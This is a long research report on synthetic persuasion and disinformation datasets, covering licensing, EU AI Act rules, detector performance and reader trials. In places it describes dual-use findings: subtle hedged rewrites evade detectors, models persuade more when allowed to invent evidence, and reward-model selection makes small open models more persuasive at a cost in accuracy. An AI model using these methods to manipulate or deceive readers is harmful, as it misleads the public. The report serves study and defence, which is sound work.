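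Anthropic released a dataset with *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024. It contains claims, arguments for them written by people and Claude models, and scores for how far readers changed their minds. In the announcement, Anthropic invites others to "investigate and build upon" the data and links to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, but does not name a licence.

The announcement describes Anthropic's policy for Claude, which forbids political campaigning, lobbying and passing off Claude's writing as human. This policy governs Claude's users, but it doesn't automatically bind someone who downloads an argument that Claude wrote in 2024.

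In Anthropic's persuasion dataset, the human-written arguments are easier to protect by copyright than the machine-written ones. Anthropic asked three people to write an argument of about 250 words for each of 56 claims, which produced 168 essays. The persuasiveness scores could be more useful to a manipulator than the essays, but they are measurements, and copyright doesn't protect facts.

### What the EU AI Act covers

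Legislation can bind people who never accepted a licence. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages, has rules on manipulation and on labelling synthetic text. These rules mainly concern AI systems and the people who build or use them, rather than text datasets themselves.

The ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Publishing Persuaficial doesn't breach the ban, but a company that trained a chatbot on the corpus to pressure people into ruinous loans could well breach it and face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

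The EU's labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, seven months after Persuaficial appeared. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a form that software can recognise, but this duty does not fall on a team that compiles the output. Amendments that the EU's institutions agreed in May 2026 gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to comply.

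Organisations that use such systems have a second duty. If they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must disclose how they produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty probably doesn't apply to a research corpus, which is meant for testing software, and a dataset openly labelled as synthetic would satisfy it anyway. Someone who reposts the texts as their own opinion might also escape the duty, because they copied a file rather than using an AI system.

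The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A commercial model such as GPT-4.1 Mini doesn't become exempt just because a university uses it. The Act also exempts research and development on a system before it goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a team that tested a persuasive bot on forum users without their knowledge couldn't rely on that exemption.

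Since August 2025, developers who bring a new general-purpose model to the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training data. The summary could reveal which developers train on persuasion datasets, but it concentrates on large sources, so a corpus as small as Persuaficial is unlikely to appear by name.

### Where a licence still makes a difference

A licence mainly influences people who want to follow it, who include most of a dataset's likely users. Universities, platforms and detection companies often check the terms before using a dataset and may avoid one that has no licence. CC BY removes that obstacle for them. The restrictions in a non-commercial or RAIL licence would fall on the same users.

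A restriction can still be useful as a public statement of what a team considers unacceptable. It gives a company's staff a reason to object to a questionable project and a hosting site a reason to remove a misleading copy. Users sometimes enforce such terms informally, as when someone quoted Llama's naming rule to a model's publisher in the Hugging Face discussion *Consider renaming the model*.

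Clear records would help careful users more than stricter wording. If a team states which model wrote each text and links to that model's terms, a company worried about the rules on competing models can leave out the texts those rules might cover. In Persuaficial, it could leave out the Gemini and GPT texts and still have the 32,640 from Gemma and Llama.

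## What the datasets do for detection and defence

Access conditions and restrictive licences also make it harder to build defences, so the case for open release depends partly on how much the data helps with that work. Researchers can use a synthetic corpus to find where detectors fail, train better ones, or make models less likely to write propaganda. So far, they have better evidence that these datasets expose weaknesses than that they fix them.

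### The F1 score

Researchers often report detection results as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the texts it should flag that it catches.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 500 persuasive and 500 non-persuasive texts. A detector flags 400 of them, and 300 of those are persuasive. Its precision is 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75, its recall is 300 ÷ 500 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67 out of a possible 1.

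A detector that flagged all 1,000 texts would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.67. A score near 0.67 on a balanced test like this one is therefore not evidence of any skill.

### Persuaficial's test

Modzelewski and colleagues also tested how well the four models that had written the corpus could detect persuasion. Each model judged whether a text was persuasive, with no labelled examples and no training for the task. The table gives the F1 scores for the English news texts.

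| Detector | Human originals | Paraphrased | Subtler | Stronger | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Across all three English sources, F1 fell by an average of 20.42% for the subtle rewrites and 0.67% for paraphrases, but rose by 5.33% for the stronger rewrites and 9.75% for the open-ended texts. These are changes relative to the score on human text, not percentage points. Machine-written persuasion is therefore not harder to detect in general. When a model has few constraints, it tends to overdo the persuasion, which makes the text easier to detect.

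Every test used the same non-persuasive passages, so the F1 scores also roughly indicate what share of the persuasive texts GPT-4.1 Mini detected. By this estimate, it detected 59% to 72% of the persuasive news originals, but only about a quarter to a third of the subtle rewrites.

Gemma and Gemini may look more robust partly because they flag more of everything. If Gemini caught nearly all the open-ended news texts, as seems likely, it must also have flagged more than 200 of the 500 non-persuasive passages, which is too many false alarms for a platform to use it.

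The subtle rewrites also affected the sources differently, lowering F1 by about 28% for news, 21% for diplomats' posts and 12% for ChangeMyView. The drop was smallest for ChangeMyView because the detectors had little accuracy to lose. They scored between 0.62 and 0.67 on the human-written comments, no better than flagging everything, probably because the forum's unsuccessful comments are also attempts to change someone's mind.

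The pattern was the same in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian, where GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 score on subtle rewrites was between 0.42 and 0.46.

Modzelewski and colleagues also compared the texts on 196 linguistic features. The subtle rewrites used "might" and plain statements more often than the originals, while the stronger rewrites used more comparatives and superlatives. A detector that relies on emphatic wording will miss a text that makes the same case in hedged sentences.

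The study measures this weakness, but the team didn't train a persuasion detector on the corpus, so the results don't show whether training on the subtle rewrites would help to catch new ones. A propagandist can learn from the same scores that asking for subtlety works better than asking for force, though that is fairly obvious.

Stronger models than these four may do much better on the subtle rewrites, and because the texts are public, anyone can check.

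### False stories and altered facts

MANYFAKE offers some evidence of how much newer models improve detection. Wang and colleagues asked a range of models whether each of its articles was fake, and the table shows the share that each of three models caught. Where there are two figures, one is for articles polished by revising a single draft repeatedly and the other is for articles chosen as the most convincing of three.

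| How the article misleads | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1, no reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| expands a false statement | 29% | 87–89% | 95% |
| invents a story on a given topic | 10–12% | 71–73% | 90–92% |
| imitates a real article | 12–13% | 59–62% | 75–77% |
| invents a context for a true claim | 1–2% | 51–60% | 70–78% |
| pairs a true claim with the wrong context | 2% | 46–50% | 63–66% |
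| changes a detail of a true claim | 1–2% | 41–49% | 61–66% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two models are from late 2025. Over that period, wholly false stories went from being hard to detect to being fairly easy, but the best model still missed more than a third of the articles in which only a detail had been changed. Adding true facts or imitating journalistic style made articles harder to detect than adding invented experts and quotations, which a detector can check.

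The gains came from better general-purpose models, not from training on MANYFAKE. The newer models' training data may also have included Snopes' verdicts on some of the claims, in which case the scores overstate how well the models would do on new rumours. Every article in the test was fake, so the figures don't show how often a model would mislabel a true story as false.

*Truth over Tricks* (2025) tests detectors on fact-checking alone. It turns questions from existing datasets into plain statements, each with either the right answer or a wrong one supplied by a model. The true and false statements look alike, and detectors that did well on standard tests scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. More examples of machine-written fakes would not solve this, because the detector has to check whether the claim is true.

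### Telling a model about malicious intent

*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* describes an attempt to improve detection by changing the instructions given to LLMs. The idea comes from inoculation theory in psychology, which holds that people resist manipulation better if someone warns them and shows them how it works.

The method first gives the model a text and descriptions of five common aims of disinformation, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views, and prompts it to label whether each aim is present and explain why. It then gives the model the text again, with this analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and prompts it to classify the text as disinformation or not.

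The team tested this with five models and three existing prompting methods. On English data, the average F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778, a gain of 9%. The gain was about 20% in six other languages, including Estonian and Polish. It was 10% for long articles and 5% for social media posts. F1 also rose from 0.789 to 0.849 on texts published after the models' training data ended, so the gain did not come only from memorised fact-checks.

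The benefit was smaller when the original prompt already included instructions to reason carefully. On MALINT, GPT-4o Mini's best score fell from 0.887 to 0.877.

None of these models was trained on MALINT. The method needs only about a page of definitions, which the team could have published without releasing the articles. Testing the method required the data, but a fact-checker can use the method without it.

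### Training detectors on examples

Training seems to help in some tasks. When the MALINT team asked models to identify all the aims in an article, small models trained on 770 labelled articles reached an F1 of up to 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the best untrained large model. The untrained models did better when looking for one aim at a time, and outscored the trained models on three of the five aims.

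*Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) compared a trained detector with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus at finding six propaganda techniques in news articles. The trained detector scored 0.67 on average, and none of the other three exceeded 0.16. These models are old, so the gap may have narrowed. But tests of models that were not trained for the task, such as Persuaficial's, probably understate what a defender could achieve by training a detector.

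Both studies used human-written training examples, which can be enough even for detecting machine-written text. Jose and colleagues trained a propaganda detector on 844 news articles written by people. It flagged 99% of the propaganda written by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3, and human annotators agreed with its classifications of 90 and 93 articles in two batches of 100 from Llama 3.1. It was less reliable on non-propagandistic articles, flagging 14.4% of Llama's and 24.5% of Mistral's. Defenders may not need a synthetic corpus to recognise blatant propaganda, but they are more likely to need one for subtle propaganda, which Jose and colleagues did not test.

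Generated examples can also protect AI assistants against scams. *Beyond Belief* trained two small open-weight models on 249 generated false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine notices, each paired with the correct action. The trained models took fewer harmful actions when tested on real scams and false claims from archives, so training on artificial text gave some protection against authentic attacks. For comparison, *Beyond Belief* also trained the same models on genuine notices alone.

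The models with this protection also completed fewer legitimate tasks, and the size of the drop differed between the two models. The protection was weaker when the researchers didn't ask for a credibility rating first, and in that case it varied between training runs for one of the models.

Putting generated examples into the prompt was less useful than training on them. A simple warning reduced harmful actions in four of the five models tested, and adding examples of misinformation did not improve on it. A defence can also look effective because it makes an assistant refuse legitimate requests along with harmful ones. The warning lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but its completion of legitimate requests also fell, from 89% to 48%.

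*Breaking Bad* suggests that a few examples can help detectors a great deal. It used Gab AI, a lightly moderated chatbot, to generate false posts about COVID-19. Detectors given no examples consistently failed, but a few well-chosen examples and instructions to reason step by step improved the results significantly.

### Training models to write less propaganda

Jose and colleagues also tried to prevent GPT-4o from producing propaganda by forbidding it in the system prompt. When a user then asked for propaganda, the researchers' detector still classified 99% of the results as propaganda.

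The team had more success when they trained Llama 3.1 further. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate neutral articles. Two other methods used pairs of neutral and propagandistic articles on the same thesis. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the model more likely to produce the neutral article in each pair and less likely to produce the propagandistic one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combined that comparison with imitation of the neutral article. The team then asked each version to write propaganda on 250 theses that were not in its training data.

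| Version of Llama 3.1 | Outputs classified as propaganda | Propaganda techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| no further training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two annotators who did not know which outputs they were reading checked 50 articles from the ORPO version. One judged 49 free of propaganda, and the other judged all 50 free of it. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned to fool the detector.

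Such training could help a company that controls its own model, because users of its chatbot can't undo the training. It does little against a propagandist who runs an open-weight model, because the original Llama 3.1 remains available. The main results don't show whether the trained model could still write a legitimate campaign speech or charity appeal.

An AI company could generate the paired examples itself. Jose and colleagues generated one example in each pair with the model they were about to train.

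### How fast a corpus ages

Detectors of machine-written text can become outdated when a new model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) give the most detailed evidence in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They used 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They then trained detectors on rewrites from different versions and set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

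A detector trained on rewrites by the same model version it was judging typically caught 99.9% of them. When trained only on the same company's earlier versions, it still caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 newer versions. But it caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta.

Detection rates fell in sudden jumps rather than steadily. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites from GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version, whereas one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those from Qwen3.8. Detectors did worst when a new model's word choice differed most from its predecessors'. Detectors trained on the latest OpenAI versions also missed nearly all of GPT-4's rewrites.

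Collecting text from every model only partly solves the problem. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 separate detectors together caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged about one in eight human-written abstracts. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

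These abstracts all come from one scientific journal, so the figures may not apply to propaganda. *LLMTrace* (2025) found no sign that a model's newness itself makes its text harder to detect, once it accounted for which models the detector had trained on. The two findings are compatible because the problem in both is text unfamiliar to the detector, not the model's age.

All four models used to generate Persuaficial predate GPT-5. A detector trained on the corpus to recognise machine writing might work well on text from other models of the same period but fail abruptly on text from a new one. Many detectors also learn the style of a particular dataset instead of general signs of machine writing, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026).

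Persuaficial's detectors are designed to find persuasion rather than machine authorship. That task should become outdated more slowly, because appeals to fear and loaded language don't change with each model release. The success of a detector trained only on human-written propaganda supports this. The corpus may therefore remain useful as a test of subtle persuasion long after it stops being a good sample of machine writing.

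General-purpose models may also make specialised training less important. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models from three generations could identify one another's writing without training for the task. The average F1 score rose from 0.23 for the oldest generation to 0.53 for the middle one and 0.93 for the 2026 models.

Even so, the newest detectors missed 13.4% of the newest models' texts and wrongly flagged 3.6% of human-written ones. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a platform were machine-written, detectors with those error rates would correctly flag about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 356 human-written posts.

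### Text that people have edited

A propagandist can have a person revise what a model writes. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that human editing harms detection more than a change of model does. It cites a study of about 6,500 texts in which experts' edits made machine-written text harder to detect, while editing by another model did not make text pass as human. *MixDetect* (2026) similarly reports that its measure of AI involvement fell when people edited machine-written text.

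Persuaficial consists of model output, and Wang and colleagues used automatic rules in their corpus to imitate a human editor's final clean-up, so neither corpus can show how well a detector would handle text that a person has reworked. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people wrote fake news with a model, and both human judges and leading detectors were right only about 60% of the time.

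A corpus of human-edited propaganda would fill this gap, but releasing it would be harder to justify because its texts would be closer to what a real campaign might post.

### What open release adds

Publishing the findings and prompts is enough to provide many of these benefits. Training detectors does require examples, but often only a few hundred, and recent ones are more useful than a large stock of old ones. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) reports substantial gains from adapting its detector to unfamiliar models with 25 examples.

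A defender can also generate text, use it once and never publish it. In *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten imaginary examples of a misleading claim, for instance that carbon dioxide is harmless plant food, and used them to search for real ones. This raised the quality of the search ranking on their main dataset from 0.299 to 0.494, on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement was small on a second dataset and disappeared on a third.

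Open data is more clearly useful when researchers check or extend one another's work. Yuan and colleagues reused 1,000 human texts and matching prompts from an earlier study, which had found that models are best at recognising their own writing. With 15 models instead of the earlier study's six, they found no consistent advantage of that kind. They generated new texts with newer models, so they did not need the earlier study's machine-written ones.

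Persuaficial's prompts and its links between each rewrite and its source may stay useful longer than the generated texts. Under gated access, approved researchers could still compare new detectors on those texts. Open release therefore mainly benefits people who would not apply or might not qualify, such as students, journalists and small fact-checking groups.

Public test texts can also end up in the training data of models that are later tested on them, which could raise scores without improving detection. A team could avoid this by publishing most of a corpus for outsiders to study and running their detectors on a few hundred texts it keeps private.

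## Trials with readers: how persuasive the generated text is

The simplest way to misuse a synthetic corpus is to copy its texts into a campaign. The harm this could do depends partly on whether the texts change people's minds. The Persuaficial team didn't test this, but other researchers have shown similar texts to thousands of readers, and some have published the texts with the readers' answers.

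### Persuasive style and attitude change

The annotators in Modzelewski et al. and the raters in Pauli et al. judged how texts were written, not whether they changed anyone's mind. Pauli et al. recruited people with degrees in the arts or humanities, who are probably better than most readers at noticing rhetoric.

The raters could usually tell when a model had toned a text down. They agreed less often that a model had made a text more persuasive, and for ChangeMyView comments they picked the version meant to be more persuasive no more often than chance. That study used older models than Persuaficial did, but it would still be risky to assume that Persuaficial's 2,000 "stronger" rewrites of ChangeMyView comments would persuade more people than the originals.

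A text may also sound less persuasive but be more effective. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that readers thought the writers of machine-written messages were better informed, more logical and less angry than the writers of human-written ones. Readers with these impressions also tended to change their opinions more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that Persuaficial's calm, hedged rewrites could be effective. Checking this would require a new trial, because the corpus has no labels for whether its texts persuaded readers.

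### Anthropic's persuasion dataset

Anthropic's dataset of 2024 does have outcome labels. Its 56 claims consist of a supporting and an opposing claim on each of 28 topics. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length as the human essays, about 250 words, using four prompts:

- make a compelling case to someone undecided or opposed;
- write as an expert in persuasive rhetoric;
- use convincing logical reasoning;
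- make the argument as convincing as possible, inventing facts, statistics and sources if useful.

The study's 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. Three people did this for each argument, and its persuasiveness score is the average change from their first rating to their second.

Arguments written by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, were about as persuasive as those written by people. Across the models, arguments were most persuasive when the model was allowed to invent evidence. Emotional and rhetorical language worked less well than logic and evidence. Anthropic suggests that people may not always check what they read.

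Other research partly supports this result. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* tested 19 models in conversations and found that the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. But PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* describes experiments with 4,607 people in which the researchers removed the influence of algorithms and bots. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's test did not compare lies with truth. A model allowed to lie can still use true facts wherever they work better.

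#### Limits of the study

Anthropic chose less polarised topics, such as ethical rules for space exploration, because people were less likely to have fixed views on them. The results therefore probably overstate how far similar arguments would move people on abortion or immigration. Even on these topics, most readers either didn't change their rating or raised it by one point.

Some participants may have raised their rating only to seem cooperative. As a check, Anthropic's researchers showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change in their ratings. This makes random answering unlikely, but people who hold firm on a familiar fact might still raise their rating of an unfamiliar policy out of politeness. Anthropic also warns that the results may understate persuasion, because people may stay close to their first answer. The study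 covered single messages in English and did not follow readers afterwards.

Anthropic did not test persuasion "in the wild", because that might have required running disinformation campaigns, which it considered unacceptably dangerous. A survey is a safer way to test whether falsehoods persuade people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The researchers then told participants about any deception, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims.

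The public dataset includes the arguments written with permission to invent evidence, together with their scores. The announcement explains the danger of a field experiment but doesn't discuss whether the scores could help a manipulator.

Other researchers have used the data extensively. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses 3,939 records, each with a reader's ratings before and after an argument, to train and test models that predict the second rating. *Persuasion Index* (2026) uses the dataset as a measure of attitude change, alongside datasets that record which argument people found more convincing.

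### Propaganda written by GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested text closer to that of a real campaign. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote three new articles on each topic, guided by three unrelated propaganda articles and a sentence or two from the original.

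In December 2021, the team asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the articles' main points. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

| What respondents read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
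| original propaganda | 47.4% |
| the best of three GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 52.7% |

These effects are large, probably in part because many respondents knew little about the claims beforehand. Only 38.7% of those who read the original propaganda considered it trustworthy, so some people seem to have accepted a claim from an article they didn't trust.

The last figure is less certain than the others. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each topic from the same readers' answers, so some of those articles may have scored highest by chance.

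Goldstein and colleagues told respondents afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false. They consulted an ethics board that considered risks to society. They argued that propagandists probably already knew what language models could do, so the benefit of measuring the danger outweighed the risk of giving them ideas. The team also published the data, but a propagandist would gain little from old articles about sanctions and Syria.

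### Policy messages

Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants gave their views on a policy, read a message and answered again. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. Compared with that group, people who read messages by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 moved 3.6 points towards a public smoking ban on a scale from 0 to 100, and 1.8 points towards a ban on assault weapons. The average shift across four other policies, including a carbon tax, was 3.2 points.

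Messages by ordinary people had similar effects to the machine-written ones, even though the people were competing for a $100 bonus. The machine-written messages worked best on readers who already leaned towards the policy, so they are more useful for strengthening support than for converting opponents. For ethical reasons, the team didn't test misinformation, but it put all its messages online.

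In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 24 models in a much larger trial, with 25,982 participants and 720 model-written messages on ten American political issues. A message from a model of average size shifted readers' views by 5.8 points. The strongest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good home computer. The smallest models were less persuasive, apparently because they often failed to write a coherent message on the right subject.

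In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel combined seven studies, including those of Goldstein and Bai, and found that models and people were, on average, almost equally persuasive. The results varied widely between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, so the analysis provides little evidence about current models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI can also match human experts at writing static text. At least with single messages, a propagandist who replaced a competent writer with a model would therefore mainly save money rather than persuade each reader more.

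### Newer trials on a common scale

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) took four policies from Anthropic's dataset, including payment for college athletes. They corrected the factual errors in AI-written messages about these policies, then showed 1,601 Americans one message each. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points.

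The team told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest. About nine in ten of those given an author believed the label, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their views. There was some evidence that older readers were less persuaded when the message was labelled as written by AI than when it was labelled as written by a human. The results date from 2024 and might differ for a label that doesn't call the AI an expert. Still, they suggest that synthetic text reposted with an honest label would lose little of its persuasive effect.

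Kalla's eight-week experiment compared covert and open persuasion about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. To test open persuasion, some participants who had used an unmodified chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end of the study.

The table converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100. Kalla's five-point scale has four steps, so each full point equals 25.

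| Trial | What people read | Compared with | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | one message | people who read an irrelevant message | 2–4 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | one message | people who read no message | 6 points |
| Gallegos and colleagues | one message | the same people's earlier answers | 10 points |
| Kalla, open persuasion | one conversation | people who chatted about something else | 12 points |
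| Kalla, covert persuasion | an assistant's occasional remarks over eight weeks | people with an unmodified assistant | 1 point |

The 10-point figure is probably too high to compare directly with the others. Gallegos and colleagues had no group that answered twice without reading a persuasive message, so their average includes any change caused by repeating the question. The policies they tested were also little discussed and not polarising, whereas Bai and colleagues included gun control. Kalla's larger figure comes from a conversation, which generally persuades more than static text.

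Goldstein and colleagues' results don't fit in the table because they are shares of people who agreed rather than average changes, and a moderate average change can move many people from disagreeing to agreeing. In Kalla's study, an average change of 12 points corresponded to a 21-point rise in the share who took the chatbot's side on a specific proposal. The 19-point effect of the GPT-3 articles may therefore reflect a smaller average change than it seems to.

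### From a survey to a campaign

These trials measure well how a text affects paid, attentive people immediately after they read all of it. Goldstein and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes. In a real campaign, most people who see a post may scroll past it.

Reach can matter more than wording. The total effect of a text is roughly

number of readers × average change per reader

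A text that moves 1,000 readers by 9 points each has a total effect of 9,000 points, while one that moves 100,000 readers by 3 points each has a total effect of 300,000. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that messages usually differ much more in reach than in persuasiveness. Some content reaches hundreds of times more people than typical content, but hardly any message is hundreds of times more persuasive than an average one. Someone who downloads a persuasive text still has to find an audience for it.

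Kalla's experiment shows how hard it can be to deliver a message. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform, and by the end the share had risen to 60%. Even if the whole effect came from that 60%, it would be only about 2 points for each person reached, so low reach was not the only reason the effect was small. The assistant's passing remarks were probably much weaker than a full argument. A campaign that posted complete articles might do better with the people it reached.

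Repetition could make a campaign more effective than a single message. Secară and Opre (2026) found that repeated exposure to slanted health news changed people's stated attitudes to dietary supplements, and that negative stories had the strongest influence. But most of these trials leave out the opposing arguments that people also hear in the real world.

The source of a message matters too. Gallegos and colleagues removed the author's name, institution and platform to test the labels alone. In a campaign, a message might be more persuasive than it was in the survey if it came from a trusted friend, and less persuasive if it came from a new account with no followers.

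Few of the trials measured whether the change lasted. In a separate test on Kalla's platform, a conversation that favoured social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later. That result may not hold for a short post. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will make political content easier to produce without making it much easier to change public opinion for long.

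### How useful a fixed stock of texts would be

A propagandist who wants to avoid a commercial chatbot can copy from a corpus or run an open-weight model. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that even a small open-weight model from 2024 could write equally persuasive messages. It could also write about this week's events.

Fresh text probably gains more from being topical than from being personalised. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor messages to individual readers and found them no more persuasive overall than generic ones. A stock of generic texts would therefore lose little by not being personalised, but it would go out of date.

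A Russian-backed news site used AI tools to publish more articles. *Generative propaganda* includes a survey experiment comparing the site's articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after it adopted the tools. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the newer articles were no less credible or persuasive. A site that can generate its own articles this way has little need for a dataset of someone else's old texts.

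How long a text stays useful depends on its subject. Persuaficial's news passages are already dated. Anthropic's dataset includes an argument for regulating AI companions that a lobbyist could still use, though they could just as easily ask a newer model for one.

A campaign could also use outcome labels to choose its texts. The choice could matter, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness varied considerably between individual messages, even after accounting for the model and the issue. People aren't very good at choosing without such labels. When Bai and colleagues had people pick the most promising of five machine-written messages, the chosen ones did only about one point better than the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic also found that its models' estimates of persuasiveness matched readers' reactions poorly, although newer models may do better.

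Anthropic's scores, however, are a rough guide for picking a single winning argument. Each score is an average across three readers, so if one of them moves by three points, the score changes by one point. A well-funded campaign could get more reliable results by testing its own messages on a paid survey panel. The ratings are more informative when someone combines thousands of them to find out what tends to work.

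## What happens when models are trained on such datasets

Someone could train a model on published texts instead of reposting them. Three teams have tested this kind of training. One collected its own conversations, and the other two used Anthropic's public dataset of arguments and readers' ratings. None used Persuaficial, so their results apply to it only by inference.

### Imitating texts and choosing between them

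In supervised fine-tuning, a developer gives the model a prompt and a sample reply, and adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce that reply, word by word. After many examples, the model picks up what the replies have in common, such as a firm opinion or a habit of citing figures.

A reward model learns from outcome labels to estimate how far a new text will move a reader. Another model drafts several replies to the same person, and the system sends the one with the highest estimate:

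chosen reply = the draft y, out of y₁ to yₖ, with the highest r(conversation so far, y)

- r is the belief change that the reward model predicts.
- k is the number of drafts.

The model that writes the drafts doesn't change. If its drafts are all much alike, the reward model has little to choose between.

### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. In three experiments, British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as cats or office work, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings.

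The usually cited figure of 76,977 participants includes some people more than once. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that 42,357 different people took part.

The first experiment supplied the training data. The team chose about 9,000 conversations for imitation, in which people's opinions had shifted more than their earlier opinions and backgrounds would predict. It used 56,283 conversations with measured belief change for the reward model. The second experiment then tried each method, and both together, on a small and a large version of the open-weight model Llama 3.1.

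| Version | Small Llama 3.1 (8B) | Large Llama 3.1 (405B) |
|---|---|---|
| no persuasion training | 5.9 points | 7.6 points |
| imitation | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| imitation and reward model | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Across both model sizes, imitation added 0.26 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reward model added 2.32 points and brought the small model level with GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the same experiment without persuasion training.

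However, the small model relied on a reward model that scored at least 12 drafts for every reply. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could close the account of a propagandist who tried this. A propagandist who wanted to avoid OpenAI would have to train an open-weight reward model instead. The team didn't test one, but the method doesn't seem to require a commercial model.

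Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, about 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, so selecting the best one makes less difference. OpenAI's own updates to GPT-4o had a larger effect, with the March 2025 version 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

Models were also 2.29 points more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence than when told only to be as persuasive as possible. That average covers a different mix of models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.32 points from the reward model. But anyone can write such an instruction without a dataset.

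#### The cost in accuracy

The team checked the claims in the conversations using a model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. For the Llama models, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9 points.

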